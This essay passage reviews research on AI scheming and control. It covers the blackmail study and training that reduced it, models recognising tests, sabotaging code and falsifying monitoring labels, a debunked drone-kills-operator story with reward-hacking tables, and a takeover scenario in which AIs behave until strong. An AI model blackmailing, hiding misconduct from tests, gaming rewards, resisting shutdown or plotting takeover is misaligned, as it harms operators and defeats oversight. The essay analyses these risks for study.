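Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming by AIs makes four of the same mistakes, though not every study makes all of them. The research relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires.

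The first two criticisms apply only weakly to Anthropic's study, which counted results over 100 runs and included a control version. The criticism about theory is stronger. The control runs show that the two pressures caused the blackmail, but removing them also made the scenario less like a thriller. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model was acting to preserve itself or continuing the story as a thriller usually would.

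Summerfield and colleagues also object that the story left the model no other way to meet its goal, put it under strong pressure and steered it towards the unethical act. They conclude that the experiment shows what models can do, but shows relatively little about how often they would do it elsewhere. They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The character's willingness to kneecap a rival doesn't show what the actor wants or would do off stage.

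Anthropic conceded much of this when it published the study. It wrote that real work usually offers more choices, and that putting so many important facts side by side may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because it seems to be in the story for a reason. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use and didn't expect these situations to be common.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Researchers who look for a vivid demonstration will choose situations that produce one, though the demonstration can still be accurate.

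Salib defends the study against the charge that its researchers steered the models toward harm. In an earlier experiment, other researchers told the model that nothing mattered except its goal. Anthropic gave no such instruction, and in some versions it assigned the model no goal. Salib sets aside whether the models have real intentions, but he thinks their conduct is best understood as purposeful, because they did almost no harm without the pressures and a great deal with them.

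The comparison with an actor is much stronger as an argument about motive than as reassurance. If a model that runs a company's email treats a real office as a story and plays the villain, the executive still receives the threat. The critics are right, though, that nobody can work out from these rates how often that would happen.

### Where the behaviour came from

All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. Anthropic has also investigated why its own models behaved as they did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that they now think this was mainly because training failed to prevent such conduct, rather than because it accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, without tools such as email.

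One suggested explanation is that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned from human writing before its safety training. It would then treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and draw on the many science fiction stories about AIs in its training data. On a related test, in which a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its safety training seemed to be tied partly to the character called Claude.

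This explanation supports much of what the critics argued. If it is right, some of the blackmail came from imitating fictional AIs rather than from any settled aim of the model's own. It also suggested a remedy of giving the models better stories.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Kutasov and colleagues first wrote thousands of situations resembling the tests, each with a tempting chance to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning the chance down. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI thinking through its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

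A different kind of training cut misconduct to about zero, working as well as the large set of near-copies of the test with a twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a *user* has the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks the AI for advice. The AI replies thoughtfully, in line with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The quality of the advice mattered, since the misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

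In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, but the blackmail rate still fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.

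These results count against the idea that a capable AI with a goal will inevitably do harm when harm is the only way to reach it. The newer models faced the same kind of story, with the harmless options again blocked, and didn't blackmail anyone. In the inequality, training raised *H*. One retrained model considered using the affair but rejected the idea, writing that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid shutdown is exactly the kind that people should shut down.

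It is uncertain how far this result extends beyond the blackmail test, which covers one situation. Kutasov and colleagues write that their checks can't rule out other situations in which Claude would choose to do serious harm. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

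### Why a zero can mislead

Training a model on scenarios close to the test can improve its score without much improving its behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, for example, included imitations of these dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

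Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also good at noticing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's misconduct on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. When researchers partly suppressed a pattern in its internal activity that went with recognising an evaluation, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. That is still far below the blackmail rates of 2025, although those came from a narrower set of tests.

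An outside replication has a similar weakness. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran the blackmail and leak stories on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In one of their two prompt styles, they told the model to list everyone affected, the likely consequences and the uncertainties before deciding. None of the 48 runs ended in blackmail or a leak.

However, each model had only three runs of each story with each style of prompt. A model that blackmailed people half the time would have a one in eight chance of never doing so in three runs. In all 12 runs of the blackmail story that used the longer style of prompt, the model also reached its length limit before stating a final decision, though its reasoning had already rejected blackmail. The result rules out a blackmail rate near the 96% found in 2025, but not occasional blackmail.

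Cooper and Velásquez suspect that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers' training now covers them. A proper test would need harder situations that fewer people have seen. One of the four models they tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of these scenarios.

People who tested models in new situations found new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) presents four case studies of leading models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, coached whistleblowers, and falsified labels that people rely on to monitor AIs. None of this is blackmail, so a perfect score on the old test would have given no warning of it. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models have broken into real outside systems.

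Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His emphasis is more pessimistic than that of Kutasov and colleagues, but the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' training on near-copies of the test failed in this way, while their training on advice and stories carried over to situations it never mentioned. Nobody has shown that the training on advice and stories carries over to every situation that matters.

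Opinions about the models themselves vary less than one might expect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (evhub), another Anthropic researcher, mentioned the blackmail study among the "issues" with current models but still thought most of those models were "pretty well aligned". He was much more worried about future ones.

Repeating the 2025 study on those future models may reveal less about their motives. Much of what Anthropic learned came from reading what the models wrote before they acted, such as Claude Sonnet 3.6's list of five options. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal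 activity directly.

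## An armed drone said to have killed its operator, and the plan to keep weapons apart from intelligence

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a drone that had killed its operator in a simulation. In his account, trainers taught the drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites and gave it points for each one it destroyed. The operator sometimes told it to hold fire, which meant fewer points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

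None of this happened, even in a simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of the talk, and headlines about a killer drone soon followed. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to SCMP's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. An Air Force spokesperson also denied to the British fact-checkers Full Fact that the service had run any such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). The fact-checkers couldn't say who had invented the story. Tuquero (2023) reported in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* that Hamilton still thought the scenario could happen.

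### A reward with a hole in it

The story is a good example of a badly chosen reward. Suppose a mission has ten missile sites and the operator forbids strikes on three of them. The table uses invented numbers to show what the drone would score under three sets of rules.

| What the drone does | 10 points per site destroyed | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 10 points per order obeyed |
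|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the drone loses 10 points for each refusal, so it gains 30 by doing anything that stops the refusals. The penalty makes killing the operator a bad move, but the drone can still get the 30 points by silencing the operator another way. If the trainers penalised attacks on the tower too, the drone could fly out of radio range.

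The third rule works better, because a drone without an operator gets no orders and therefore no points. But since the drone scores points for holding fire when told to, it could report every barn and bus as a possible missile site and collect 10 points each time the operator refuses a strike.

The first rule gives the drone the same kind of reason as Russell's coffee robot, which does better if nobody can switch it off. But Willison (2023) quotes the society's summary of the talk, in which the human gave "the final go/no go". If the drone needed an explicit yes to fire, killing the operator would leave it unable to score. The story therefore makes sense only if the designers let silence count as a yes, and they could correct that mistake without changing how the drone scores points.

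Machines do exploit flaws in their reward systems. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), Paul Scharre, who has written several books on military AI, described a program learning to play Tetris. It played poorly at first, but it learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell so that it never lost. Scharre said that surprises like this usually happen because a system takes its instructions literally or finds a trick in the scoring, and rarely because it understands its situation and turns on its controller.

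Unlike the Tetris program, the drone story isn't evidence about how machines behave, because whoever made it up also decided what the drone would do. A real drone that learned by trial and error would first have to hit the operator by accident, often enough to learn that this raised its score. Somebody would also have to put the operator into the simulation as something a missile could hit.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the drone incident could have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. His view was reasonable in 2023, but newer systems can work out a step they have never tried, as several language models did when they let an executive die in Anthropic's fictional server-room scenario.

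People still used the drone as evidence after the correction. PJ Media's *Surprised by Peril*, an opinion column, called its behaviour a classic example of an AI doing what it was told in a destructive way, and argued that such a failure might be possible despite the denial. It might be, but the argument for that has to rest on the reasoning about rewards or on real examples like the Tetris program, because the drone story adds nothing to either.

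Even if the story were true, it would only weakly support the claim that an AI would attack its builders first. The drone kills its operator and then destroys a tower. It never attacks the trainers, although they set the points and retrain it when they dislike the result. A drone that cares only about its score on the current mission has no reason to stop them from retraining it afterwards. The trainers would become an obstacle only if the drone had a goal that extended beyond the mission.

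### Arming the machine last

One response to the story is to build the drone without missiles. Intelligence doesn't automatically come with weapons or hostility. A trained model is a file of numbers on a computer, while a missile is a physical object that someone else makes in a factory. Builders could therefore make the model first, study it for as long as they liked, and connect it to weapons only if they came to trust it.

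This plan is good at catching mistakes that an AI isn't trying to hide. A drone with a faulty reward, for example, will make the same mistake with simulated missiles as with real ones, as long as the simulation includes the situations in which things could go wrong. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that one of her first thoughts on hearing Hamilton's story was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation".

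The plan is much worse at catching an AI that behaves well only because it would lose a fight. Suppose two AIs each have a peaceful option worth 54, on the scale from the paperclip example, where getting everything it wants is worth 100 to an AI. Neither loses anything extra if an attack fails. The first doesn't mind violence, and the second counts it as a loss of 60. While they are unarmed, an attack has a 5% chance of success, so it is worth 5 to the first AI and −55 to the second. Both values are below 54, so both AIs behave perfectly.

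Now suppose the builders give them weapons that raise the chance of success to 70%. The first AI attacks, because an attack is now worth 70 to it and peace is worth 54. The second doesn't, because an attack is worth only 10 to it. The builders could not have told the two apart from years of good behaviour, because neither AI had a reason to attack before it had the weapons.

The builders could try to find out by giving each AI a weapon that secretly doesn't work. This helps only if the AI believes the weapon is real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far less often in runs where it wrote that it was in a test. Reading the AI's internal activity might work better, but then the builders would rely on that evidence rather than on the long unarmed trial.

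A human recruit faces a similar trial before getting a gun. It works fairly well, partly because instructors have met thousands of similar people, and partly because most people willing to kill a colleague can't hide it through years of training. Nobody has that sort of experience with an AI more capable than its examiners.

### When someone else adds the weapons

If builders can add weapons to a finished AI, so can other people. A model that was harmless when its builders released it may become dangerous when a customer connects it to a weapon, even if the model itself doesn't change. A company can refuse to sell to that customer, but once it has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies. Alex Stamos, of the AI security company Corridor, says in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that people can also more easily remove the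 safeguards permanently from models with published weights.

A company that keeps its weights private has more control, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests it may still have little. Anthropic sold Claude to the US military for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models.

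Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) takes a position close to "weapons later". He writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

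He worries that an AI controlling these weapons would make mistakes and lack a trained soldier's judgement, not that it would turn on its commanders. More testing could settle much of that worry. But he objects to mass surveillance because he thinks it would damage democracy even if the AI worked perfectly.

The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the two restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it. In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the supply chain risk designation, the first ever applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation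 Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts six days later.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

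On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors. The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

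Meanwhile, the Pentagon found other suppliers, adding xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By early October it had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC story summarised in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). This took about two months longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems, including the Maven Smart System, where it had sorted and analysed intelligence.

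The AI portal and the new suppliers don't show that any of these models now chooses targets. But Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own models. If the Pentagon decides to put an AI in charge of a weapon, it can look for a company that agrees or train its own model. "Weapons later" would need every capable supplier to agree, or a law that bound the Pentagon.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. In a democracy, elected governments are supposed to decide which weapons their armies use, and Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon rather than private companies. A commander also has good reason to avoid equipment that might stop working because its manufacturer disapproves of the mission. But builders worried about arming an AI too early would want it to refuse to fire when it shouldn't fire, even though the customer may see that restriction as a defect.

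### Who can switch off an armed AI

The lawsuits also depended on how much control builders keep over a model after they deliver it. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off Claude once it was running on the government's secure systems. In a later filing quoted by the news site Law&Crime, Anthropic wrote that the Pentagon had abandoned its claim that the company held an "operational veto" over Claude. Anthropic said the Pentagon now worried that the company might secretly build in limits before delivery and that military testers might miss them.

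Once a model runs on a military network that its builders can't reach, only the officers and technicians who operate it can switch it off. If such an AI wanted to stay on, it would gain little by attacking its builders. They could still replace it by delivering a new version, but the military would have to agree to install it.

An armed AI would probably be operated by a customer, whose staff would be the ones telling it to stop. In this one respect, Hamilton's drone is more realistic than the usual picture of an AI turning on the company that made it.

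### What an AI could do without a weapon

All this assumes that an AI is fairly safe until somebody arms it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs without bodies or weapons could still defeat all of humanity. He set aside why they would want to, and considered whether they could win if people, for some strange reason, kept building AIs that worked together to overthrow them.

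Karnofsky assumed that the AIs could do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer at home, not that they would be superintelligent. There could be a great many of them, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computers to run lots of copies. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that there could be several hundred million copies, each running for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

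Karnofsky compared AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thought we would be worried about those people even though none of them could set foot on Earth.

People could switch off the servers, and Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need somewhere to run that was safe from shutdown. But he thought they could probably get people to rent property for them through payment, deception or threats. They might also stay on a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. In his account, they mostly behave until they are strong enough to win, much as people planning a revolution avoid small, hopeless attacks on the government.

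He also considered whether AIs owned by different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He thought this wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to work together, since the outcome would then depend on the strength of all the AIs compared with that of all the people.

The argument makes it hard to believe that an AI is harmless just because it has no weapons. People without weapons can hire someone who has them, and so could an AI with money. But Karnofsky is estimating what the AIs could do if they already agreed with one another, and getting several hundred million copies to cooperate in secret might be difficult. The copies would start out on computers that a company pays for and can count. As AI Impacts points out, they would also depend on people to keep the electricity on, at least at first. His case is much weaker for a single model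 with access to one company's email, although even that model might be able to seriously harm the people there.

AI models have done some damage without weapons. Michigan Public reported that in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems while trying to complete security tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes experts who blamed preventable human mistakes in setting up the tests, one of whom rejected the idea of an "autonomous rebellion".

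### The same drone without missiles

Keeping weapons away from an AI lowers its chance of winning a fight, which is sometimes enough to prevent one. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of winning with weapons and a 10% chance without them, and it doesn't mind violence or fear the penalty for failing. If winning is worth 100 to it and its best peaceful option is worth 20, it attacks only if it is armed. If people are about to switch it off and its best peaceful option is worth only 2, it attacks even without weapons.

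Withholding weapons therefore works best on an AI that has something to lose, and it may not work forever. An AI that earns money, gains allies or learns to break into other computers could raise its chance of success back to 40% without being given a weapon. Until then, people have more time to notice a problem, and a failed attack would probably kill fewer of them. These are good reasons not to arm an AI, even for people who doubt it would ever want to attack.

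But an AI without weapons can still have a reason to work against its operator. Suppose the Air Force took the missiles off Hamilton's imaginary drone and used it only to find targets for a human crew. If the drone still scored 10 points for every site the crew destroyed, it would miss out on 10 points each time the operator refused a strike. It couldn't kill the operator, but it could overstate its confidence in the three doubtful sites, and if the operator believed the drone, it would gain the same 30 points as before. To take away its reason to mislead anyone, the trainers would have to reward it for identifying sites correctly, whatever the operator then decided.
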